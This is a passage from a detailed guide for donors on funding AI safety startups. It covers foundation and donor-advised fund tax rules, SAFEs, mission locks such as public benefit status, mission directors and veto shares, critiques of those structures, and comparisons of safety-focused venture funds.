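Private foundations have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, as The Tax Adviser's *Planning for private foundation grantmaking* explains. Program-related investments (PRIs) count toward that amount, according to the IRS's *Qualifying distributions*. If a foundation with $100 million in investment assets has to distribute about $5 million, a $1 million PRI would leave about $4 million to distribute in other ways.

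If the startup later repays the $1 million, the foundation has to add it to the amount it must distribute that year, according to the accountants Miranda and Brown. The foundation therefore can't simply keep the money, but it could give it to a cause other than AI safety.

The foundation could instead buy the shares as an ordinary investment with the 95% of its assets that it doesn't have to distribute. That purchase wouldn't count toward payout, so it needn't replace a grant, and the donor should compare it with the foundation's other investment options. But the IRS can charge a tax of 10% of the investment if the managers put the foundation's charitable work at risk by failing to use ordinary care. It judges them on what they knew at the time, so a careful investment that loses money isn't a violation.

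### Checking how a company uses the money

A private foundation that gives to a company has to exercise expenditure responsibility, meaning it has to make sure that the company spends the money on the agreed purpose. For this rule, the IRS treats loans and PRIs as grants. IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes the main steps:

1. Before paying, look into the company's history and managers.
2. Get a signed promise to use the money only for the agreed purpose, keep records and return anything it spends on something else.
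3. Collect reports on the spending and the progress of the work.
4. Report the grant to the IRS.

A foundation can owe tax on a grant because of a paperwork mistake. When one foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline, the IRS still treated the grant as taxable. But if a company misuses a grant, the foundation can avoid the tax by taking reasonable steps to recover the money and stopping further payments.

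The rules for a PRI are similar, but the company also has to send the kind of yearly financial report a commercial investor would expect. The IRS's *Terms of program-related investments* adds that a company may not be able to return misused money to a shareholder in full, because the law limits what companies can pay their owners. A lender is in a stronger position to recover the money. The company also can't use the money to influence legislation, so a testing startup couldn't spend it on lobbying for mandatory audits.

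US foundations can fund foreign companies in the same ways. According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, the company has to accept equivalent restrictions, and a sworn statement or a lawyer's opinion is usually enough to show that the agreement imposes them.

A recoverable grant can fit these rules too. In 2018 the IRS agreed that a foundation's planned loans to groups that help underserved children and families would be PRIs. Ezel's *Private Letter Ruling 201821005* reports that the foundation could charge no interest, require only partial repayment or forgive the debt. Other foundations can't rely on that ruling, but they don't need one of their own to make a PRI.

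### Donor-advised funds and the Seldon SAFE

A donor-advised fund can't pay individuals without a tax penalty. It can pay a company only if the payment is for a charitable purpose and the fund exercises expenditure responsibility, as Morgan Lewis' *IRS Proposes Regulations for Excise Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor-Advised Funds* (2023) explains. The detailed rules were still a proposal in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966*. Many sponsors avoid the work of expenditure responsibility by giving only to established charities.

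Manifund is more flexible. Its arrangement with Seldon Labs, the startup accelerator, works roughly like this:

1. The donor gives money to Manifund, which is a public charity, and can normally deduct the gift.
2. The donor chooses Seldon, and Manifund decides whether to approve the project.
3. The money goes to Seldon's public benefit corporation in exchange for a SAFE.
4. Seldon spends some of it on running the programme and invests some in the startups it accepts.
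5. Any returns go to the donor's Manifund balance.

AISTOF invested $350,000 in Seldon, which itself owns shares in startups. If a donor made the same deal, any money from the sale of a startup would go to Seldon before it reached the donor. If $350,000 bought 5% of Seldon, and Seldon owned 5% of a startup that sold for $100 million, Seldon would receive $5 million and the donor's share would be $250,000. That is less than the original investment, and Seldon might spend the $5 million on its next group of startups instead of paying it out.

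Seldon may own part of several successful startups, which would improve these numbers. But a donor without good reason to expect that should judge the SAFE mostly as they would a grant to an accelerator. Seldon warned that some of its companies might drift away from safety-critical problems, and a standard SAFE doesn't let the investor ask for the money back if they do.

### Funding a team before it chooses a legal form

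Founders often have to choose between a nonprofit and a company before they know whether anyone will buy their work. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn proposes paying a team to explore the question for six months. If the team finds a business, it starts a public benefit corporation and the funding becomes shares. If it doesn't, the team starts a nonprofit and the funding becomes a donation.

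Hobbhahn names four programmes that are "almost like this": def/acc at Entrepreneur First (EF), 50Y's 5050, Catalyze Impact and Seldon. He names none that does exactly this. Seldon's last programme accepted only for-profits, so it couldn't offer the donation half of the deal.

A donor could write their own agreement. Suppose they provide $150,000, which converts at a cap of $5 million if the team starts a company. They would own 3% of it before later rounds. The agreement would also have to cover a few awkward points:

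- The team might start a nonprofit after six months and turn it into a company later. Apollo took about two and a half years, so the right to shares should last for several years.
- A company might use the research without formally succeeding the original project. The right should cover any company that the founders start with the work.
- The donor can't deduct the money as a gift and also keep the right to shares personally. A charity should hold that right instead.
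- The team may consist of two people with no organisation. A donor-advised fund can't pay them directly, so they would need a fiscal sponsor or a charity such as Manifund.

A venture fund loses its investment whenever a team chooses to become a nonprofit, so it has a reason to pick teams that look commercial and encourage them to start companies. A philanthropist can be more neutral, which makes funding undecided teams a good use of charitable money, even though most of the money will probably never come back.

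Teams that stay nonprofit could repay early donors out of later grants. A reader of Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) suggests that if a small funder gives a project $50,000 and a large funder later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of the larger grant should go back to the small funder. Small funders would then have less reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving might support anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already has a similar system for some early grants. But a small donor can't count on repayment unless the large funder has agreed to it.

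### When a nonprofit becomes a company

Employers usually own the research their staff produce, so a nonprofit's code, data and unpublished methods normally belong to the nonprofit, not to its founders. If the project had a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor may own them. Donors don't own any of this work unless the grant agreement gave them rights.

The founders can't simply take this property with them to a new company. According to the IRS's *Inurement/private benefit*, a charity can't operate for the benefit of private interests, including its creator's. The rule is strictest for insiders such as directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026). Outsiders may benefit incidentally from charitable work, so a grant can help a company's shareholders a little without breaking the rule.

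The new company therefore has to pay a fair price, and an independent valuation, like the one Apollo commissioned, helps show that it did. Early research is hard to value because it hasn't produced any sales, and anything the nonprofit has published may be worth little to a buyer. Most of the price may be for unpublished tools, data and the organisation's name.

Underpaying can be costly. Suppose a public charity sells research worth $3 million to its founder's company for $1 million. The excess benefit is $2 million, and the initial tax on whoever received it is:

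25% × $2 million = $500,000

If nobody corrects the deal in time, a further tax of 200%, or $4 million, is due. A director who knowingly approved the sale could owe up to $20,000, and the charity could lose its tax exemption.

Private foundations face a still stricter rule, which generally taxes sales to insiders even at a fair price. A nonprofit with only one or two funders may count as a private foundation, so founders who might want to start a company later should check the nonprofit's status early. The nonprofit must keep the proceeds of a sale, and anything else it still owns, in charitable use. State regulators also oversee charities' property, so founders need advice on state law.

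Earlier donors should expect no money back. Manifund tried to estimate what donors miss out on, using the example of Timaeus, whose founders joined Resolution in 2026. Manifund's regrantors, people who direct its donors' money, gave Timaeus $143,000 of the $599,700 it raised in 2023. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, its share is $32 million, or 53 times what it raised in 2023. At that rate of growth, the $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme had given out in total.

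The comparison makes early donors look more successful than they were. Coefficient's grant pays for future research, and nobody offered to buy Timaeus for $32 million. Manifund also chose one of its most successful grants as the example. But the example shows that a donor who wants later returns has to arrange for them before making the gift.

A donor can ask that a future company pay the nonprofit partly in shares. The donor can also ask for the research to be free for anyone to use, which protects its public value even if the nonprofit closes. But this would make the research worth less to a new company, so the founders may resist if they are already thinking about investors.

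### Paying for results

A donor can also help a company by promising to buy something from it. For example, a donor might offer a testing startup $25,000 for each of 20 audits of freely available AI models, to be paid only when an independent reviewer approves the work. If the startup completes all 20, it has $500,000 in sales and the public has the audits, but the donor gets no shares.

This kind of guarantee suits work that a reviewer can clearly accept or reject. Global health funders have used similar guarantees for medical products. It works much less well for open-ended research, because nobody can specify a discovery in advance. The startup has to pay its staff before it finishes the first audit, so it may need a loan or an advance payment as well.

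Manifund is keen on such agreements for AI safety work, although the example it gives is small, at $10,000 for three long essays from a magazine, The New Critic. But under the rules proposed in 2023, a donor-advised fund that buys services directly would have to exercise expenditure responsibility, according to Steptoe's *IRS Issues Proposed Regulations Governing Donor Advised Funds*.

A prize works in a similar way but lets several teams compete. A donor who wants a better way to detect deceptive models might offer $500,000 for the first method that passes a set of hidden tests. This could attract people the donor has never heard of, but teams that can't afford to work for months without pay will stay away. The losing teams may also together spend more than the prize is worth.

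Investors can cover those costs in return for part of the prize. In an example from Manifund, a team needs $5,000 to build a tool for predicting pandemics, and an investor pays $3,000 for half of any later reward. If the tool works and a foundation decides it was worth $18,000, the investor receives $9,000. This arrangement only works if a foundation is willing to pay for work the team has already done, so an investor should find out who the buyer will be before putting in any money.

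## Protecting a company's safety purpose

A standard SAFE doesn't limit how a company spends the money, so founders who promise safety research can later drop it. A mission lock is any legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose. To judge one, a donor needs to know who has the power to enforce it, when they can use that power, who can take it away, and how much harder the lock makes it to raise money.

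| Lock | Who holds the power | When they can use it | Who can remove it | Cost in fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Directors, and shareholders with a large enough stake to sue | When profit and purpose conflict | Usually the board and a majority of votes | Low |
| Mission director | A board member independent of founders and funders | At any board vote | Whoever can replace the director or change the charter | Fairly low while mission directors are a minority |
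| Outside trust | Trustees who elect some of the directors | At board elections | Depends on the charter and the trust's own rules | High for most startups |
| Founder shares with extra votes | The founders | At any shareholder vote | The founders, perhaps under pressure from a new investor | Moderate |
| Veto share | An outsider such as a charity | When the company tries to do something on an agreed list | Its holder, if the charter is well written | High if the list includes a sale |
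| Profit cap | A charity that receives anything above the cap | When returns pass the cap | Whoever can change the company's governing documents | Very high if the cap is low |
| Founders' pledge | The founders | Whenever they choose to honour it | The founders | Almost none |

### How the locks work in small companies

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is cheap but gives a company's purpose only weak protection. Directors of a Delaware PBC meet their duty to balance profit and purpose if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that some sensible person could approve. Only shareholders who alone or together own at least 2% of a private company can sue to enforce that duty. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), the legal scholar Gad Weiss cites critics of OpenAI who found no report of any such lawsuit in Delaware.

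Apollo Research has gone further by setting aside two board seats for directors who can put the mission first. These mission directors, who hold the third and sixth seats, must be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress. The board had three seats when Apollo Research announced this, so he could break a tie between the other two directors, but together they could outvote him. The announcement left out who appoints mission directors and who can remove them. A donor should ask, because a director whom the founders can replace isn't very independent.

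A mission director can also end up isolated. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) points out that directors who represent the public interest tend to lack money, staff and support from shareholders. A small budget for outside advice would help with the lack of money and staff.

Luthien's charter allows an outside body, called a Mission Guardian Entity, to elect one director. But Luthien has put off the appointment without setting a deadline, so this protection has no effect yet. The founders' shares also have seven votes each, while other shares have one, so the founders can win an ordinary shareholder vote as long as they own more than an eighth of the company.

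The founders' extra votes protect the mission only while the founders believe in it. Both have signed pledges to uphold it, and breaking those pledges might embarrass them, but the two founders would control any vote to change the mission.

A veto share can bind founders as well as investors. A charity might hold a single share that lets it block a change of purpose, the removal of a mission director, or a sale of the company. The charter also has to require the charity's consent to cancel the share, because otherwise a majority could vote to cancel it.

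Profit caps are the least useful way to protect a small company's safety purpose. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money. In the earlier example of a startup that sold for $500 million, the donor made 25 times their money, so a cap like OpenAI's would not have reduced their return. A much lower cap would drive away venture funds, which rely on a few huge successes.

### Weiss's case against relying on locks

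Weiss asks whether policymakers should encourage AI startups to adopt structures like these. He concludes that the idea is fragile, mainly because people without votes can still have a lot of power.

He gives the example of a startup that has almost run out of cash. Its product would do 5 units of good if released now, or 15 if released after the company adds a safety feature. The investor refuses to provide more money unless the company releases it now. A director who cares only about the public would agree, because the public would get nothing if the company closed. The investor can therefore reduce the public benefit by 10 units without using any votes.

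Founders and staff can apply the same kind of pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after almost all the employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered him a job. Three of the four directors who had wanted him removed lost their seats. A small testing company might face this pressure from an AI developer that can cut off access to its models.

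Weiss also doubts that outsiders will make better decisions. They have less reason to put profit first, but they know less about the technology than the founders do, especially early on. They might block a harmless product because they don't trust the founders' assurances, or miss a danger that an engineer would have noticed.

He thinks profit caps are easy to get around because some investors want something other than a share of the profits. He cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to technology. An AI developer that buys a stake in an evaluator might care much more about influencing its testing than about the financial return.

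A cap on an owner's returns can make that owner oppose safety work that would raise the company's value on average. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one can receive at most $50 million. A safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. On average, the uncapped owner gains $2.5 million and the capped owner loses $2.5 million, because the capped owner bears half of any loss but gets none of the gain.

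Weiss also does not think special legal forms add much. Directors of an ordinary company can spend money on safety if they believe it will pay off in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Venture investors seldom sue founders anyway, because other founders would then avoid them. An ordinary company can also give chosen shareholders a veto, in its charter or by contract.

Weiss argues that these modest benefits come with several drawbacks. Investors who can't control when the company is sold will want a lower share price. Founders may put in less effort if outsiders can remove them over a debatable safety question, and employees may prefer a company that doesn't cap the value of their shares. An unfamiliar legal form can itself deter investors, who meet dozens of startups for each one they fund and may not take a second look. Most founders aren't famous enough to get away with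 unusual terms. A company could avoid most of these drawbacks with a structure that changes little, but in a shorter version of his argument, Weiss suggests that such structures may be better understood as public relations.

#### Replies to Weiss

Weiss's argument about informal power is convincing, but it applies less to a company that doesn't urgently need money. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing, while a testing company with steady customers might need $5 million. Weiss says outside control works better when a startup depends less on investors. A donor can therefore strengthen a mission director's position by asking the company to keep six months of cash in reserve, or by offering a loan when an investor makes unacceptable demands.

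Outsiders' lack of expertise also matters less for the decisions that most worry a donor. A mission director can object to closing the research team or selling training environments to AI developers without understanding all of the company's code. Weiss accepts that outsiders do better when a decision depends more on its effects on society than on technical details.

His legal argument partly supports stronger legal protections for a company's safety purpose. If an ordinary company can give a charity a veto, founders can do so under any legal form. Courts are reluctant to second-guess directors, which protects directors who neglect safety as well as those who spend money on it, so a donor has good reason to want a veto in writing.

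An article on the legal site LexBlog argues that a company's structure can't prevent governance failures but can make them visible. If a mission director resigns and explains why, donors and staff learn something they might otherwise have missed. But the article gives leaders more credit than structures. It contrasts Anthropic, which resisted demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, with OpenAI, which had more elaborate safeguards and didn't visibly resist. One dispute can't settle whether leaders matter more than structures, but it is a good reason to look closely at the founders as well as the charter.

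Some scholars worry that these locks are too strong. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who object that unelected directors can override investors. A donor may want directors to have that power, but ordinary investors will see it as a risk, and the company may need their money later.

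### Whether the locks at OpenAI and Anthropic held

OpenAI's 2019 structure combined caps on investors' profits with control by a nonprofit. The caps, which cost investors money, gave way first. By late 2024, news reports said that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the caps within two years. OpenAI then proposed that the nonprofit give up control in return for shares.

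Critics asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to step in, and OpenAI revised the plan. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit still appointed the company's whole board, but every owner held ordinary shares and the caps appeared to be gone. The attorneys general had influence because they oversee charities, so a startup that has been a PBC from the beginning has no such official overseeing it.

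In 2023, Anthropic gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the role of protecting its safety purpose. The trust's five members have no financial interest in the company. After Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the trust elects four of the company's seven directors.

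The trust has less power than this suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust chooses three directors alone, but the fourth needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. The founders also have a special share with 50.1% of the votes in elections for the other three. To form a majority, the trust therefore needs a director the founders' committee accepts, and the founders need one the trust nominated. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

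The trust's original terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without its consent. If a startup advertises an outside trust, a donor should check the trust's terms for a similar clause.

Anthropic has planned for its founders' departure. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover. Founders who hold extra votes in a small company should similarly decide what happens to those votes if one of them leaves.

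These arrangements didn't stop Anthropic from raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the range it had set eight days earlier, though investors might have paid more without them. The sale fits Weiss's view that sought-after companies can insist on unusual terms, so it is weak evidence of what a five-person startup could get. Public shareholders have also had little time to put pressure on Anthropic's arrangements. According to Head Topics, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

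### From a 1% stake to a sale

Suppose a donor's SAFE converts to 1% of a testing company just before its first priced round, when the founders own 89% and the staff own 10%. The company is a public benefit corporation and follows Apollo's rule on mission seats. The founders' shares have seven votes each, as at Luthien, and a charity can veto any sale or change of purpose. The company sells a fifth of itself in each of three rounds.

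| Stage | Donor's stake | Founders' votes without the extra votes | Founders' votes with them | Mission directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 1% | 89% | 98% | 1 of 3 |
| After the first | 0.80% | 71% | 95% | 1 of 4 |
| After the second | 0.64% | 57% | 90% | 1 of 5 |
| After the third | 0.51% | 46% | 85% | 2 of 7, or 1 of 5 |

In the first round, the lead investor joins the two founders and the mission director on the board. Companies usually rewrite their charter at each round, so every protection in it can be renegotiated. PBC status and the mission director's seat will probably survive because the investor gives up little by keeping them. The donor may also have a side letter, a separate agreement with the company. It normally continues unless the donor agrees to end it, which the new investor may ask the donor to do.

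In the second round, another investor joins the board and wants the charity to give up its veto over a sale. Neither the founders nor the investor can remove the veto without the charity's consent, but the investor can refuse to invest. If the company has only three months of cash left, the charity may then have to choose between its veto and the company's survival. It could offer to give up the veto over a sale if it can keep its veto over changes to the company's purpose.

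The third round would leave the founders without a majority if they didn't have extra votes. The new investor may insist that they give up those votes, and the founders can comfortably refuse only if they have another offer.

The investor also wants a board seat. Under Apollo's rule the sixth seat goes to a mission director, so the investor would take a seventh. The board would then have two founders, three investors and two mission directors, and neither the founders nor the investors could win a vote alone. But if the investor took over a founder's seat instead, the board would stay at five, the second mission seat would not be created, and investors would have three of the five votes. A rule that reserves a fixed share of the board for mission directors would prevent this.

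**Sale.** A large company offers to buy the startup. Most investors sign a drag-along agreement, which forces small shareholders to sell once an agreed majority approves the deal. The agreement often includes a promise not to sue the directors. The donor therefore can't stop the sale, and the charity can block it only if it kept its veto over a sale in the second round.

After the sale the buyer controls the board and can rewrite the charter, so the mission seats, extra votes and PBC status last only if the buyer agrees to keep them. Unilever agreed to a similar arrangement when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, leaving an independent board in charge of the social mission, but the two sides later fought in court over that board's authority. Code and tests that the startup has already released under an open licence are safer, because people can keep using them whatever the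 buyer does.

### Terms a small investor can get

Someone investing $100,000 can't expect a board seat or a veto. But they can ask for cheaper protections before the first priced round, while the founders still control the charter:

- **A specific purpose.** "Reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI" rules out more than "responsible AI" does.
- **A deadline for any appointment the founders have put off.** Luthien, for example, could promise to fill its mission seat before its first priced round.
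- **A yearly report.** This commits the company in writing to answer the donor's yearly questions about researchers, customers and dropped projects.
- **Notice of major changes.** Thirty days' warning before the company changes its purpose or removes a mission director gives donors time to object. The company may have to keep a sale secret until it has signed the deal.
- **A mission director who can speak publicly.** The company should let a director who leaves explain why, apart from confidential details.
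- **An open licence for named work.** This suits tests and research tools better than the product the company sells.

The donor should put the most important promises in a side letter, because a SAFE ends when it converts into shares. Investing alongside others who want the same terms also helps. Two donors with 1% each could meet Delaware's 2% threshold for a lawsuit, but if three rounds like the ones above diluted their stakes, it would take four such donors.

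A lock can be worth asking for even if it helps only slightly. In the earlier example, a company's work is worth as much as $3 million given to the best alternative grant. If a lock raises the chance of that work happening by one percentage point, and the founders wouldn't have adopted it without the donor, it adds 0.30 per dollar to the value of a $100,000 investment. If the lock also cut the average return by a tenth, the value of the hypothetical startup's returns would fall by only 0.06 per dollar.

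But if the lock made the company one percentage point more likely to run out of money before doing the work, the whole gain would disappear. Before asking for a term that later investors would have to accept, the donor should ask the likely lead investor whether it would deter them from investing.

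## Assessing mission-focused funds and angel networks

A donor who has no time to read charters and negotiate side letters can pay a fund manager to do it. Several venture funds say they back only companies that make AI safer or more secure. A fund also spreads the money over many startups, so the donor is less likely to lose all of it.

### What the fees do to the comparison

Suppose a donor commits $100,000 to a fund that charges 2% a year for ten years and keeps 20% of the profit. Fees take $20,000, so startups receive $80,000. If they return 1.5 times that amount, as in the starting case for the hypothetical startup, the fund gets back $120,000. The manager keeps a fifth of the $20,000 profit and the donor receives $116,000, which lowers M from 1.5 to 1.16.

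The direct good drops too, because only 80% of the money reaches a company. With the other estimates unchanged, the total per dollar is:

0.8 × 0.3 × 1.5 + 1.16 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82

The same startup scored 1.05 when the donor invested directly. A manager can make up the difference by choosing better companies or helping them more than the donor could, but the advantage has to be large. Even if the companies doubled the money invested in them, the total would be only 0.95.

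A fund also adds a second test of additionality, because the donor's money has to make the fund larger and the fund's money has to make a difference to the startups. If the fund would have raised half of the donor's $100,000 from somebody else, the direct good halves again and the total is about 0.64.

These numbers apply to safety funds and other venture funds alike. They mean that a manager's good intentions aren't enough, and that a donor needs to find out what the manager does that other investors wouldn't.

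### Three specialist funds

The table compares the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), Juniper Ventures and Halcyon's venture fund. Most of the facts come from the people involved: Ralston's *Accelerating Safely*; The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*, an interview with Halcyon's founder; and an announcement by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. "Ask" marks a point that a donor should raise with the fund.

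| | SAIF | Juniper, Fund II | Halcyon's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Geoff Ralston, former president of the accelerator Y Combinator | Nick Fitz and Griff Bohm, who have both founded and sold companies | Mike McCormick, a former partner at a large venture firm |
| Thesis | Anything related to AI safety or security | AI assurance only | Making the world secure and resilient as AI advances |
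| Stage | Before the seed round | Mainly pre-seed and seed | Usually a company's first or second round |
| Cheque | $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap | Ask | Up to $5 million, sometimes more |
| Investors | Undisclosed at launch | DNV's venture arm, among others | People McCormick describes as aligned with the mission |
| Some holdings | Lucid Computing, AI Underwriting Company, Chimera Cybersecurity | Apollo Research, Alien Labs, Workshop Labs | Goodfire, AI Underwriting Company |
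| Exclusions | Fully autonomous weapons | Ask | Ask |
| Test of mission fit | Ralston's judgment of the people and the idea | Ask | What the founders gave up, and how they govern the company |

These funds sometimes back the same startups. SAIF and Halcyon both own part of the AI Underwriting Company, and Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures*, a database entry, lists both Halcyon and Ralston as investors in a $4.2 million round for the startup Asymmetric in January 2026. A donor who invests in two of these funds may therefore be less diversified than they expect.

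#### SAIF and the broad definition

Ralston wants to fund alignment and interpretability tools, information security products, tools for spotting disinformation, early warning systems for new pathogens, and software that helps countries negotiate treaties. He writes that SAIF is "open on domain" but selective about founders and ideas.

The money comes with weekly office hours and help with applying to Y Combinator, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*. If the cap is post-money, $100,000 buys 1% of the company, as in the earlier SAFE example. At this stage, a small cheque and good advice might decide whether a company gets started. But some founders Ralston picks would have got into Y Combinator without him, and SAIF's money helps them much less.

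According to Superscout, an investor directory, SAIF has invested in more than 25 companies. At $100,000 each, 25 investments would total $2.5 million, as much as DNV alone put into Juniper's second fund. Ralston declined to tell McKay how large SAIF was, who had invested in it or how many startups it would back.

A broad definition lets in companies that do useful work with little connection to severe risks. Chimera Cybersecurity, for example, protects small businesses from digital attacks, but a donor worried about misaligned AI would probably not have chosen it. Lucid Computing, whose technology proves where an AI model is running, is more promising. Its customers are ordinary organisations, but a similar method might one day help governments check that a country is keeping to an AI agreement.

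In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety has to become profitable to spread widely, and says that investors who back safety startups are seeking returns. But he thinks purely commercial work is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems and permanent authoritarian surveillance. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained research to address those. A donor who cares mainly about these dangers can accept his assessment and expect SAIF to reduce them only modestly.

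#### Juniper and its commercial investor

Juniper launched its first fund in 2024. DNV committed $2.5 million to its second after working with Juniper for about six months. The fund's first three investments were in Apollo, Alien Labs (which verifies the identity of people and AI agents) and Workshop Labs (which builds private AI systems for handling sensitive data).

In 2024, Juniper published a report on the market for AI assurance technology. *Assuring growth* (2024), by the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, used that report to argue that the UK could win an outsized share of the market. The definition it adopted covers interpretability tools, compliance software, controls on access to models, and ways to label AI-generated content. The market for all these products is much larger than the market for those that reduce severe risks, and an investment firm has an obvious reason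 to prefer the larger number.

The research firm Gartner (2026) has more recently forecast that the market for securing AI will reach almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2027 figure is a 68.7% increase over the previous year, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. All three figures are far below the $20–40 billion that Ho's and Hobbhahn's comparisons with other industries suggest if firms spend $400 billion a year on AI.

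The estimates don't contradict each other, because assurance includes audits and insurance as well as security. A market of $7.7 billion is enough for some startups to do very well. One that won 5% of it would have $385 million in sales and, if valued at ten times sales, be worth almost $4 billion. But large security companies will compete for the same customers, and a fund that expects a market of tens of billions should be able to say who will spend the money beyond $7.7 billion.

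DNV has its own plan to invest in AI assurance, and it wants AI that industrial customers can trust in dangerous settings. It could help Juniper's companies a great deal because it knows how to turn a safety test into a standard that whole industries adopt. It could also become a customer of some of the startups or even acquire them.

It also gives Juniper a reason to favour products that DNV's customers need. A company running an oil platform wants proof that an AI system won't misread a pressure gauge, but has less reason to pay for research on whether a frontier model is scheming against its developer. Juniper's investment in Apollo is some evidence that it still supports that research, though Apollo now also sells a monitor to ordinary firms.

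DNV's influence depends on what rights it has beyond those of an ordinary limited partner. If Fund II raised $25 million, DNV would supply a tenth of it, and Juniper would want DNV to invest again in the next fund. A donor can ask whether DNV sits on an advisory committee, sees information about the startups early, or has the right to invest alongside Juniper. This is worth asking because few corporate funds in the survey Weiss cites put financial goals first.

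A donor should also ask how much of Juniper's money goes into late rounds. F4 Fund's *Juniper Ventures* describes a firm that concentrates on pre-seed and seed companies, but Goodfire named Juniper among the investors in its $150 million round in February 2026. Juniper may have had good financial reasons to join. But Goodfire was already worth more than $1 billion and the round had many large investors, so Goodfire would probably have raised the same amount without Juniper.

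#### Halcyon's charity and its fund

Halcyon began as a nonprofit and later added a venture fund. McCormick had found venture capital too narrow because it can't pay for policy work or open research. The nonprofit looks for people who have run companies or held senior posts in government or academia, and helps them move into AI security, AI safety or biosecurity. It makes grants, holds retreats, gives career advice and helps start organisations. McCormick said in the interview that it had started 16 organisations, which had raised about $250 million. That total includes money they might have raised without Halcyon.

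Goodfire shows how the two halves fit together:

1. McCormick met Eric Ho, who was running a recruiting company and had become worried about AI but didn't know what to do about it.
2. The nonprofit gave career grants to Ho and to the company's head of AI, and both left their jobs.
3. At a Halcyon retreat, they met researchers and settled on interpretability.
4. They founded Goodfire, and Halcyon invested in its seed round.

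The founder of the AI Underwriting Company similarly got a career grant while he was deciding what to do, then investment for a business that insures AI agents. McCormick estimated that about a third of the fund's deals, or perhaps a quarter, start this way. By the time the fund invests in such a founder, McCormick may have known them for more than a year, while other investors sometimes get two days to decide.

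For Goodfire, the grant seems to have made more difference than the investment. Ho told McCormick that he would quit if he had a grant, whereas Lightspeed led Goodfire's seed round and could probably have replaced Halcyon with another investor. McCormick also says that people usually value Halcyon's network more than its money, and the nonprofit runs most of that network. A donor who admires what Halcyon did for Goodfire may therefore have more reason to give to the nonprofit than to invest in the fund.

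But a grant to the nonprofit can also enrich the fund's investors. McCormick compares the nonprofit to a venture firm's platform team, the staff who help its companies find customers and employees, and says the fund benefits from the nonprofit's relationships. Suppose the nonprofit spends $200,000 on grants and a retreat for two founders. The fund then invests $500,000 in their company and gets back $10 million. If the fund's manager keeps 20% of the profit, the manager gets $1.9 million and the investors get $8.1 million. Unless the nonprofit has a share of the profit, the donors who paid for the grants and retreat get no money back to give away again.

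The arrangement could also affect who gets help. A manager who earns a share of profits has a reason to give career grants to people likely to start companies, and to encourage an undecided grantee to start one. The grantee may find it awkward to turn down an investment from the person who paid for their year off, or to ask another investor for a better price. Halcyon staff member Ross Matican has the title "Investor & Grantmaker", according to *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

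There is some evidence that Halcyon resists this pressure. It has started many nonprofits, and McCormick says he doesn't mind which form a founder chooses as long as the project is ambitious. Most of his investments come from outside the grant programme. But because of the rules on private benefit, donors should expect the nonprofit to explain clearly how it keeps itself separate from the fund. They can ask whether the fund pays for the nonprofit's help, whether the nonprofit gets part of the manager's share of the profit, and who decides on a grant when the fund might later invest.

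McCormick is also the fund's only general partner, so a donor relies heavily on his judgment. He likes not having to persuade an investment committee, since the one at his old firm stopped him from making some unusual investments. He consults an advisory board whose members include people leading alignment research at Anthropic and cybersecurity at Google DeepMind. They know the field well, but their employers could be customers or rivals of the startups they discuss.

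### Smaller funds, programmes and angels

Lionheart Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Metaplanet also invest in this area, and their stated aims are even broader than SAIF's. Lionheart wants transformative technologies to develop wisely, Mythos backs socially useful technology for a period of rapid AI progress, and Metaplanet, Jaan Tallinn's investment firm, supports evidence-based innovation in general. Almost any well-meaning startup could claim to fit these aims, so a donor would learn more from a list of each fund's recent investments. The list would also show whether the fund is still investing, since a website can stay up for years after a fund's money runs out.

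Four programmes help people start companies or nonprofits, and all four were active enough for Hobbhahn to recommend them in January 2026:

- **5050**, from Fifty Years (the 50Y that led Apollo's seed round), runs for 12 to 14 weeks and helps scientists and engineers start AI safety companies. It wasn't taking applications early in 2026.
- **def/acc at Entrepreneur First** covers defensive technology of many kinds. That could include medical software, which has little to do with AI risk, or autonomous weapons, which SAIF excludes.
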